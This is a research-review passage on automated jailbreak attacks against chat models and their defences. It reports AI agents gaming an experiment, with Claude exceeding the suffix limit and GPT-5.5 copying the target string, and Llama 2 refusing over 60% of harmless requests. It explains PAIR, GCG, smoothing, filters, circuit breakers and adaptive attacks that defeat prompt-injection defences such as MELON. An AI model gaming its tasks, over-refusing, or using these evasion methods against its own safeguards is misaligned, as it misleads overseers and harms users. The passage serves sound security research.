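Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) searches over whole messages in ordinary language. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, based it on social engineering, in which one person talks another into breaking a rule. PAIR uses three models in a loop.

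1. An attacker model, which has instructions to get a particular harmful answer, writes a prompt.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge model decides whether the reply is a jailbreak.
4. If it is not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict. It writes down what should improve, then tries again.

The instructions suggest one of three strategies: logical argument, an appeal to authority, or role-play. In the main experiments, 30 such conversations ran in parallel for at most three rounds each, so the target received at most 90 prompts per request. Its replies were at most 150 tokens long, for a maximum of 13,500 output tokens. Even if each token counts as one run of the model, this is far fewer than GCG's 256,000 runs, although it leaves out the computation used by the attacker and the judge.

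| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% | 3% | 0% | 73% |
| GCG | 56% | 2% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ten popular handwritten jailbreaks, average | 56% | 0% | 20% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

PAIR often jailbroke Vicuna, Gemini and the GPT models, and hardly ever Llama 2 or Claude. Each successful jailbreak of Vicuna cost less than three cents, but PAIR could not replace a dependable test, because a near-zero success rate could mean either that the target model was safe or that the attacker model was not persuasive enough.

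The measured success rates also depend heavily on the judge. Zou and colleagues had reported 99% for GCG on Vicuna, against 56% here, but they used different requests, a different version of Vicuna and a different judge. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three human experts. Zou's check for refusal phrases wrongly counted 23% of harmless replies as jailbreaks. The judge Chao and colleagues chose, Meta's Llama Guard, made that mistake only 7% of the time but missed 47% of real jailbreaks, so the true rates for both attacks may be higher than the table shows.

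Readable prompts transferred better to some models. Of the prompts PAIR found on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's suffixes. Neither kind worked on Claude 2.

### The trouble with forcing an agreeable opening

All of these attacks except PAIR search for a prompt that makes the reply begin in a certain way. That goal is easy to compute, but reaching it does not guarantee a harmful answer. In 2025, Geisler and colleagues described a case where GCG found a suffix that gave the desired opening a probability above 60% on Google's Gemma 7B. The model's reply began as intended but continued harmlessly.

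They called this an inconsistent objective, a term from Tramèr and colleagues' work on image defences. An objective is consistent if a better score always means a stronger attack. When it is inconsistent, even a perfect search can fail, and anyone who mistakes that failure for robustness will overestimate the model's safety. A fixed opening also doesn't account for differences in how models would phrase a harmful answer.

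Their alternative is to maximise the expected harmfulness of the model's replies:

$$\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

where x is the prompt, y a reply drawn from the model, and R(y) a score between 0 and 1 from a judge model. The model produces y one discrete token at a time, so the attacker can't simply differentiate through the reply. Geisler and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard technique from reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores of a few sample replies:

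$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)\right] \nabla_x \log P(y_i \mid x)$$

The bracket is each reply's harmfulness score minus the average score of the other replies. If one of four replies is fully harmful and the other three are harmless, the harmful one gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, and each of the others gets 0 − 1/3, or about −0.33. The search then changes the prompt to make the harmful reply more likely and the rest less likely.

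At the start of an attack, a well-trained model produces no harmful replies to learn from. The researchers therefore included the agreeable opening from the earlier attack among the samples, and once the model produced a harmful reply of its own, they kept that too. The search could use the opening as an initial guide and drop it later.

| Model | GCG, forced opening | GCG, new objective | PGD, forced opening | PGD, new objective |
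|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective helped in every case, though barely for PGD on Llama 2. The figures come from a single run per request. The search can also exploit the judge's mistakes, since judges from the same family guided the GCG attack and scored it. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem of this kind in a random sample of replies.

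They then tested GCG's two steps, proposing swaps and choosing among them, separately on Llama 3. With the same selection method, random proposals did worse than gradient-based ones, so the gradient carries some information. But random proposals selected with the new objective beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Gradients of the old forced-opening objective were also good enough for proposing swaps, as long as the new objective was used to choose among them. For these attacks, the objective used for selection mattered more than the quality of the proposals, which also helps explain why Andriushchenko's random search could work without gradients.

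Andriushchenko's attack doesn't fit the theory well, because it aimed at a single opening word and its reported success rates were still near 100%. This may be because its template gives the model a structure for the entire reply, so a reply that starts as instructed is more likely to continue that way.

Other attacks still force the model's opening words but change what those words are. AdvPrefix picks openings to suit each model. When Geisler and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama 3 with an added defence, it raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 14%. Their own new objective reached 50%, measured on the subset of requests for which they could start from the undefended model's harmful replies. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* added a loss term aimed at the model's internal tendency to refuse.

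### How the methods compare with one another and with people

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so a filter can catch them. Matthias Hein, who had built AutoAttack with Croce, worked on *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which compares attacks under a shared limit on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is. The limit serves roughly the same purpose as the perturbation bound for images. The researchers computed perplexity from how often short word sequences occur.

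With this limit in place, the original GCG and random search almost never succeeded. The researchers then changed both attacks to stay below the limit. The modified attacks lost some strength but still beat every other method, including those designed to write natural-looking text. Most of the other methods succeeded on fewer than half of the requests to models with substantial safety training.

In October 2025, after attacking twelve defences for chat models, Nasr and colleagues called gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommended methods that work on the text directly. Two of the methods they used were reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write better attacks, and a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the changes. They considered these promising but less reliable than PGD is on images. Against one defence, which adds a protective text to the prompt,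 the gradient attack still succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning.

The two verdicts concern different questions. The 2024 comparison ranks published attacks on ordinary safety-trained models under one rule, and one of its two winners uses no gradient. Nasr and colleagues asked which attack to use against an unfamiliar defence, where a method that sometimes fails for no clear reason is a poor choice.

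They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the genetic algorithm succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. This suggests that automated search missed attacks that people could find. A scenario counted as solved if any participant solved it, so the result does not show that a typical person beats the algorithm.

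### Search algorithms designed by AI agents

*Claudini*, by researchers at MATS, in Tübingen and at Imperial College London, gave AI agents the task of improving the search algorithm itself. The agents wrote programs that search for jailbreak prompts, whereas the language model in PAIR writes the prompts directly. The agent, which was Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, received the code and results of 33 earlier methods. It then proposed a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and studied the result, repeating this about a hundred times.

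One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best earlier method got 19 of the 40 past the filter, while the best algorithms from two separate runs of the agent got 30 and 32. The agent's algorithms did better by finding suffixes that generalise. The earlier methods reached a lower loss on the training request (0.02 against 0.13 for the better of the agent's two algorithms) but a much higher loss on new requests (0.91 against 0.23).

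In another experiment the agent had to make three small models output random strings of tokens. Random strings have no meaning for the search to exploit, so the task tests only the optimiser. The agent's best algorithm built on a continuous relaxation of the token choice, the approach that PGD for text also uses. Its loss on new strings was 0.26, compared with 2.45 for the strongest older method after a hundred rounds of automatic tuning. The same algorithm also made Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents, output a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best older method succeeded in 82%.

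The agents mostly combined and tuned existing methods, and their few new ideas were ways to escape when a search got stuck. When Claude had only GCG to start from, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The agents also cheated at times. Late in one run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and tried many random starting points, which lowered its training loss without helping on new requests. GPT-5.5 noticed that it could copy the target string into the starting suffix, and the researchers told it to stop.

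All of these algorithms need the target's weights, and the researchers did not consider them a step change in jailbreak strength. The tasks also avoided the problem with forced openings, because the forced output was all the attacker wanted. For a filter it was the verdict "safe", and for Meta-SecAlign it was the chosen word. An attacker who wants a long and useful harmful answer still needs a loss that measures whether the model gives one.

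## Image-era defences and benchmarks rebuilt for chat models

While some researchers looked for better ways to jailbreak chat models, others, often from the same groups, tried to defend them. In 2023 they started with defences from the image field: voting over noisy copies, filtering suspicious inputs, rewriting inputs and training on attacks. In 2024 they proposed a defence that acts inside the model. They also built public benchmarks that year, taking the goals, and in one case the code, from RobustBench.

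### Voting over noisy copies of a picture

Randomized smoothing gives an image classifier a mathematical guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter start from any classifier f and build a new one, g, which returns the label that f gives most often when the picture carries random noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\left[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

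The noise ε follows a bell curve of width σ, separately for each colour value. Suppose f gives the most common label to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and any other label to at most a share p_B. Then no attacker can change g's answer as long as the change to the picture, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, stays below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

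where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius R is 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier that would produce the measured shares. An attacker who alters the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the worst classifier has a flat border at right angles to that shift. In the example, after a change of size 0.5, even this classifier would give the original label to 61% of the copies, so the vote would stay the same. The proof assumes nothing else about f, so it covers every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented.

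A program can only estimate the shares by sampling, so the guarantee can fail with a small probability that the user chooses in advance. The guarantee also covers only small changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. An attacker who changes every colour value of a 224 by 224 picture by 8/255 moves it about 12 on the same scale.

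### Voting over misspelled prompts

In *SmoothLLM* (2023), Robey, Wong and colleagues adapted the vote to jailbreaks after noticing that GCG suffixes are fragile. Without a defence, the suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. Replacing a tenth of the characters in each suffix with random ones reduced the success rate to below 1%.

1. Make several copies of the prompt, for example ten, and change a small percentage of the characters in each at random. The changes can fall anywhere, because the defence doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.
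2. Let the model answer every copy.
3. Use a judge to decide which answers are jailbreaks. In the main experiments this was a check for stock refusal phrases.
4. If more than half are jailbreaks, return one of those at random. Otherwise return one of the other answers.

Suppose the model refuses each of ten copies with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that it refuses at least six is

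$$\sum_{t=6}^{10} \binom{10}{t}\, 0.8^{t}\, 0.2^{10-t} \approx 0.97$$

so the vote raises the chance of a safe reply from 80% to 97%. (The defence also treats a tie as safe, which makes it 99%.) But the vote works against the defender when most copies comply. If the model refuses each copy with probability 0.4, it refuses six or more of the ten only 17% of the time.

It is reasonable to treat the copies as independent in this calculation, since the program draws fresh random changes for each one. The 0.8 is harder to justify. To calculate it, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. In their experiments on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, including 95 in the suffix. If the defence changes 16 characters, their formula gives a refusal probability of about 0.99 per copy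 when k is 5 and about 0.78 when k is 8.

SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. The image guarantee is calculated from vote shares that the defender can measure for each image, and it covers every change within the radius. SmoothLLM's depends on k, the number of character changes needed to break the attacker's suffix, and an attacker can look for a suffix that survives more changes. The guarantee also assumes that the judge classifies replies correctly. When the changes made a prompt unreadable, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and the judge counted this as a jailbreak because the reply contained no refusal phrase.

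The results for PAIR show that prompts in ordinary language are less fragile than GCG suffixes. On the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the defence, which changes characters in the prompt, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 82% to 47%. On GPT-4, PAIR's rate fell from 50% to 25%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a later variant that rewrites the prompt without changing its meaning.

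The vote needs one answer per copy, which takes little computation compared with the hundreds or thousands of samples that image smoothing uses. But the defence makes the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. When 5% of the characters were changed in each of 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues argued that GCG cannot attack their SmoothLLM defence directly because random sampling and a yes-or-no vote have no gradient. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had defeated image defences of this kind by averaging over the randomness and substituting a smooth function for the steps without a gradient. Robey and colleagues tried a similar attack, replacing the random character changes with random token changes, averaging the loss over the copies and running GCG on that average. The resulting suffixes were no stronger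 than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is limited evidence that the defence holds, because the substitute differs from the real defence and GCG often misses prompts that work.

SmoothLLM's developers reported that the defence reduced the success rate of random search to near zero. Results were less favourable on JailbreakBench, which four of them helped to build and which uses different requests and a different judge. There the defence cut the success rate of Andriushchenko's template with random search from 90% to 0% on Llama 2, but only from 89% to 68% on Vicuna and from 78% to 56% on GPT-4.

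### Filters and paraphrases

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests text versions of three image defences: detecting attacks, cleaning the input and adversarial training. The researchers wanted to know how well simple adaptations would work, since none of the three had fully protected image classifiers.

Their detector used perplexity, which a language model can compute from the probability it gives to each token of the prompt:

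$$\log \mathrm{ppl} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The perplexity filter averages the negative natural logarithm of each token's probability given the text before it. The average is 2.3 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 9.2 if every token has a probability of 0.0001. The filter rejects prompts above a threshold, which Jain and colleagues set at the highest value for any unmodified request in AdvBench, the benchmark from the GCG paper. A second version checks each stretch of ten tokens separately, so that fluent text elsewhere in the request does not mask a short nonsense suffix.

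Both filters caught practically every GCG suffix, but the first also rejected an average of 6% of ordinary instructions and the second 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter used alone and suggested passing flagged prompts on to other defences.

An informed attacker can add perplexity to the loss, so that the search looks for suffixes that are both effective and fluent. Carlini and Wagner had beaten image detectors by combining two goals in this way. GCG struggled to do the same. Its best compromise, a ten-token suffix, made the model comply with 52% of requests but passed the second filter only 32% of the time. However, a weak search can make a defence look strong. In 2024, other researchers modified GCG and random search to stay under a perplexity limit, and both became somewhat weaker but still worked. Andriushchenko's template with random search needed no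 modification. In JailbreakBench, it still jailbroke Llama 2 on 73% of requests with a perplexity filter in place.

Another defence had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model received it. The paraphrase usually dropped the suffix but kept the request, which the target then refused.

| Model | GCG attack | GCG attack, paraphrased | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
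| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing brings the success rate back to roughly what it would be without an attack, so it does little for Alpaca, which complies with nearly everything anyway. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10 to 15%. An attacker who knows the paraphraser can search for a prompt that makes it output the adversarial text. Jain and colleagues showed this with Llama 2 as the paraphraser, which reproduced a ten-token adversarial string exactly.

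Researchers also tried splitting tokens into smaller pieces, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but Vicuna then complied more often with harmful requests that had no adversarial suffix.

Jain and colleagues concluded that filters and rewriting worked better for text than they had for images, because searching over text takes so much computation. The GCG attack on language models used five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker by the number of model runs instead of by the size of the change, since nobody checks whether a prompt looks normal. Their argument depends on text attacks continuing to need this much computation, and they acknowledged that better search methods could make language models as hard to defend as image classifiers.

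### The cost of adversarial training on text

Adversarial training was the image defence that held up when re-tested, but it requires generating new attacks throughout training, which takes far more computation with GCG than with gradient steps on images. Running GCG that often took too much computation for Jain and colleagues, so they mixed harmful prompts written by people into the training data and taught the model to refuse them. GCG still succeeded on 95% of requests. When they also trained the model to make the harmful answers less likely, it repeated words such as "cannot" in reply to almost everything.

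Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found a way to include GCG in training with less compute. Generating one GCG suffix took them 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), updates the model 500 times, using eight attacked prompts each time. Generating a new suffix for each prompt would take more than 1,300 processor-hours. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 suffixes. For each update, it takes eight from the pool, improves them with five GCG steps and returns them. To keep the suffixes varied, it resets a fifth of the pool every 50 updates. The whole training run took 128 processor-hours.

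Each R2D2 training update combines three losses. One lowers the probability of the opening the attacker wants, one raises the probability of a fixed refusal, and one keeps the model good at ordinary conversation. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. R2D2 was less effective against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, much as adversarially trained image classifiers mainly resist the kind of change they were trained on.

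An alternative that takes less compute is to attack the model's token embeddings, or the activations in a later layer, during training. The formula of Mądry and colleagues stays the same, except that δ is now a change to these values instead of to pixels. Ordinary gradient steps work on them, and the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues needed only about nine steps.

The developer has to limit the size of the change, but cannot base the limit on what people would notice, which was possible with pictures. If the limit is too tight, a real suffix may affect the activations more than any change used in training. If it is too loose, the model must learn to resist changes that no text could cause, and may become worse at ordinary requests. Training on altered embeddings was not new in 2023. Jain and colleagues cite a 2019 method that used it to improve a language model's performance, not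 its security.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a defence that needs no attacks during training. The team included Andriushchenko and three of the researchers behind GCG (Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson). They reasoned that countless prompts can draw out a harmful answer, but the model must pass through similar internal states to write it. A developer could therefore disrupt those states, whatever the prompt.

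The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals. For a model that already refuses well, the researchers deleted the harmful requests and kept only the answers, because otherwise the model's refusal would hide the states they wanted to change. They then trained a copy of the model with two losses:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\right), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert_2$$

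h_old and h_new are the activations of the original model and the copy on the same text. The first loss applies to harmful answers and is zero once the angle between h_old and h_new is at least 90 degrees. For example, if h_old is (3, 4), the loss is 0.96 when h_new is (4, 3) and zero when h_new is (4, −3). The second loss applies to ordinary text and keeps h_new close to h_old. When the copy starts to write something harmful, its activations shift away from those that would produce the answer in the original model, and the text usually becomes incoherent.

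The table shows the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded, according to the original claims. "Prefilled reply" means the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. The average also includes five other rows.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, R2D2 | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
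| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilled reply | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Changed embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3. R2D2 did better only against GCG, the attack used to train it, and against a multilingual attack, which succeeded on 4.7% of requests with R2D2 and 7.3% with circuit breakers. Scores on MT-Bench, a standard conversation test, fell by less than 1%. Circuit breakers also made the models refuse more ordinary requests, but the rates stayed low, rising from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3.

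The comparison with R2D2 on ordinary ability is less certain because the reported MT-Bench scores differ. In their circuit-breaker paper, Zou and colleagues report 7.60 for the undefended Mistral model and 6.00 for R2D2, a loss of 21%. Mazeika and colleagues report 6.5 and 6.0, a loss of 8%. The circuit-breaker paper's main text gives the loss as "over 8%", which fits Mazeika and colleagues' scores better than its own table.

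Zou and colleagues also applied circuit breakers to a model that accepts images. Under projected gradient descent attacks with a bound of 32/255, the model complied with 84% fewer harmful requests than it had without them. They contrasted this result with standalone image classifiers, which remain vulnerable, but acknowledged that circuit breakers would not help those. A classifier's labels are not harmful in themselves, so it has no harmful state to disrupt.

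The argument that the defence works against any attack assumes that the harmful answers in the training set cover the states an attacker could use. The researchers' own tests suggest that they don't cover them all. When the researchers trained on a single category of harm, such as cybercrime, the defence worked best on that category and less well on others. An attacker may also reach a harmful answer through states that the training did not affect. Of the researchers' tests, their embedding attack came closest to searching for such states. Within about a month, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported a 100% success rate with a few changes to that attack.

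### Two benchmarks for jailbreaks

Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test procedures in earlier papers on automated attacks. Changing only the number of tokens the model generated during evaluation could alter the measured success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench, from February 2024, and JailbreakBench, from April, both tried to standardise the procedure, as RobustBench had done for images.

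| | RobustBench (CIFAR-10) | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 10,000 pictures | 510 harmful requests, 110 of them with pictures | 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones |
| Limit on the attacker | 8/255 per colour value | None on the prompt's content | None on the prompt's content |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, run on each model | 18 attacks with shared settings | Any attack, with the prompts stored publicly |
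| What counts as success | A wrong label | A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B decides (a text-matching program for copyright) | Llama 3 70B decides |
| Length of reply | – | 512 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Result | Ranking of classifiers | Comparison of 33 models and defences | Ranking of attacks and defences |

HarmBench covers more kinds of harm than AdvBench. Some of its requests come with background text, such as notes on a person the model is asked to write a misleading message to. The researchers wanted these to be requests that a search engine couldn't answer. In a small test, one researcher spent ten minutes searching for an answer to each of 20 requests from several collections, and found answers to half of the AdvBench sample but to none of the requests with background text. HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to comply, even if its answer is wrong, so that a weak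 model doesn't look safe only because it is incompetent.

HarmBench tested 18 attacks and found that none worked on every model, though every model was vulnerable to at least one. Robustness varied widely between model families but did not increase with model size within a family. This fits the earlier finding that GCG's success depends heavily on the model tested.

Chao and colleagues took JailbreakBench's website code from RobustBench and concentrated on making results reproducible. They store each attack's prompts, replies and number of queries, so others can check a claimed success rate without repeating a compute-intensive search. Submissions may not use the Llama 3 judge during an attack, because a method could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The benchmark also includes harmless requests, to show whether a model has become safe by refusing too much. Llama 2 refused more than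 60% of them and Vicuna refused 9%, so part of Llama 2's resistance to jailbreaks comes from excessive caution.

RobustBench ran AutoAttack on each new classifier, but JailbreakBench's first comparison of defences reused prompts that Chao and colleagues had found on the undefended models. This was a static attack, the kind Carlini had warned image researchers about. Chao and colleagues acknowledged that it was possibly the simplest type of evaluation and that the true success rates could only be higher. They had left out standard attack code because they expected each defence to need its own attack, and they hoped that others would submit one. The benchmark therefore accepts adaptive attacks but does not guarantee that any defence has been tested against one.

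Two years later, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still described HarmBench as a standardized benchmark for automated attacks and highlighted R2D2 as part of the same package. A fixed list of requests goes out of date slowly, because anyone can put the same requests to a new model. JailbreakBench's stored prompts are more likely to go out of date, because Chao and colleagues found them using models from 2023 and early 2024. One popular handwritten jailbreak in the collection worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna but none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had already blocked it.

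## Adaptive testing lapses and returns, 2024–2026

By 2019, image researchers had rejected the practice of testing defences only with old attacks. Such tests became common again with chat models, and JailbreakBench's first comparison of defences was one. In October 2025, a team that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had helped set the standard for testing image defences, re-tested twelve defences and broke most of them.

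### Two early warnings

In October 2023, about three months after GCG, Leo Schwinn and three colleagues predicted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that defences for chat models would repeat the pattern of image defences, where later tests had refuted most of the promising claims. They thought image researchers had been slow to adopt good testing practice, so they proposed rules for text early. A paper on a defence should specify the system prompt, the part of the input that the attacker controls, the number of tokens they may change and the output that counts as a success. It should also state whether the attacker may use images or alter the embeddings. Schwinn and his colleagues advised keeping these limits as loose as was reasonable, since a defence that resists only a narrow kind of attacker may fail if one limit changes.

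Schwinn and his co-authors demonstrated this on a defence with a mathematical guarantee, which Kumar and colleagues had published a month after GCG. The defence uses a second model to check every possible substring of the prompt for a harmful request. Adding a suffix to a harmful request can't hide it, because the request alone is still one of the substrings. Schwinn and his co-authors therefore changed the request to one for a script that can "do things" in an operating system, then used GCG to find a suffix that made the target model begin its reply by promising a script that exploits vulnerabilities. The checker flagged neither the request nor the suffix. The work took considerably less than a day.

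The proof was sound, but it covered only attackers who write out the harmful request. The demonstration was a single example, which refutes the guarantee but doesn't show how often the defence fails. The script in the reply worked by grouping web addresses, so it probably wouldn't have helped a hacker.

In April 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues argued that each model needs its own attack. Their standard prompt template never worked on GPT-4o. A template rewritten for that model worked on 72% of requests, and adding a random search over suffixes raised this to 100%. Suffixes transferred from GPT-4 all failed on Claude 2.1, but writing the beginning of the model's reply worked, although this took up to 100 tries per request and the judge wrongly counted some of the replies as jailbreaks.

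R2D2, the model trained against GCG, was the clearest case. The best attack in the HarmBench suite had succeeded on 61% of requests. Andriushchenko and his co-authors adapted a prompt to R2D2 and reached 100%, though on a different set of requests. They had noticed that R2D2 had learned to refuse a request followed by a suffix, so they arranged their prompt differently. The same prompt did worse on Llama 2. They concluded that testing with even a large suite of static attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. "Static" is not quite accurate for HarmBench, because some of its attacks run a fresh search on each model, but nobody had adapted them to the model under test.

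### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere, chose twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Most had published attack success rates near zero. For most of the prompt-injection defences they used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant with tools for email, calendars or chat carries out a user's task while some of the data it reads contains the attacker's text.

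Each attack repeatedly proposes candidates, scores them, and uses the promising ones to propose more. The researchers ran this loop in four ways.

- **Gradients.** They used GCG, and only against one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model with no safety training writes a prompt, receives the defended system's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. Training then adjusts its weights so that it writes more prompts like the successful ones. It also received the methods section of the paper on the defence.
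- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the best earlier attempts, and another model comments on each result and scores it from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
- **People.** More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, and shorter attacks earned more points.

The table gives the best automated result that they describe for each defence.

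| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective text to the prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
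| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Has the same aim, for assistants with tools | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with Google's own detector | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
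| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the assistant twice and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

The figures aren't comparable across rows because the researchers followed each defence's own test procedure. The four detectors protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's.

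Schwinn had already broken circuit breakers in 2024 by altering embeddings, which requires access to the model's weights. The 2025 attack reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench using ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks. That grouping fits poorly, because Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on harmful answers and deliberately left out attacks.

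MELON, a defence against injected text, was easier to beat when the attacker knew how it worked. It runs the assistant once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise whatever the tools returned. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, such as sending a particular email, the user's request can't be the cause, so MELON treats the action as caused by injected text. The search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 without being told about MELON, because some of its texts happened to work only in the first run. Given the paper and the code, it soon found text that told the assistant to ignore the planted instructions if its task was to summarise a file. The action then didn't appear in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

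### What the static tests had hidden

Nasr and colleagues report that AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the two defences that work through the prompt, while their own search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Their detailed results, on 80 scenarios, show how much both rates depend on the model behind the defence. Each cell gives the fixed attack's success rate first and the search's second.

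| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Meta-SecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 5% / 96% | 0% / 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 1% / 99% | 0% / 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 4% / 99% | 0% / 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 64% | 0% / 49% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 84% | 0% / 71% |

The 1% attack success rate was for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model on which only 5% of the fixed attacks succeeded even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attacks. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so any new defence tested on that model with AgentDojo's standard test would have shown a 0% attack success rate, even if the defence did nothing.

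GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the paper's conclusions. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences added no robustness, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on this model from 75% to 47%, a large gap to arise by chance across 80 scenarios. The search had only one run per scenario, and they expected that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

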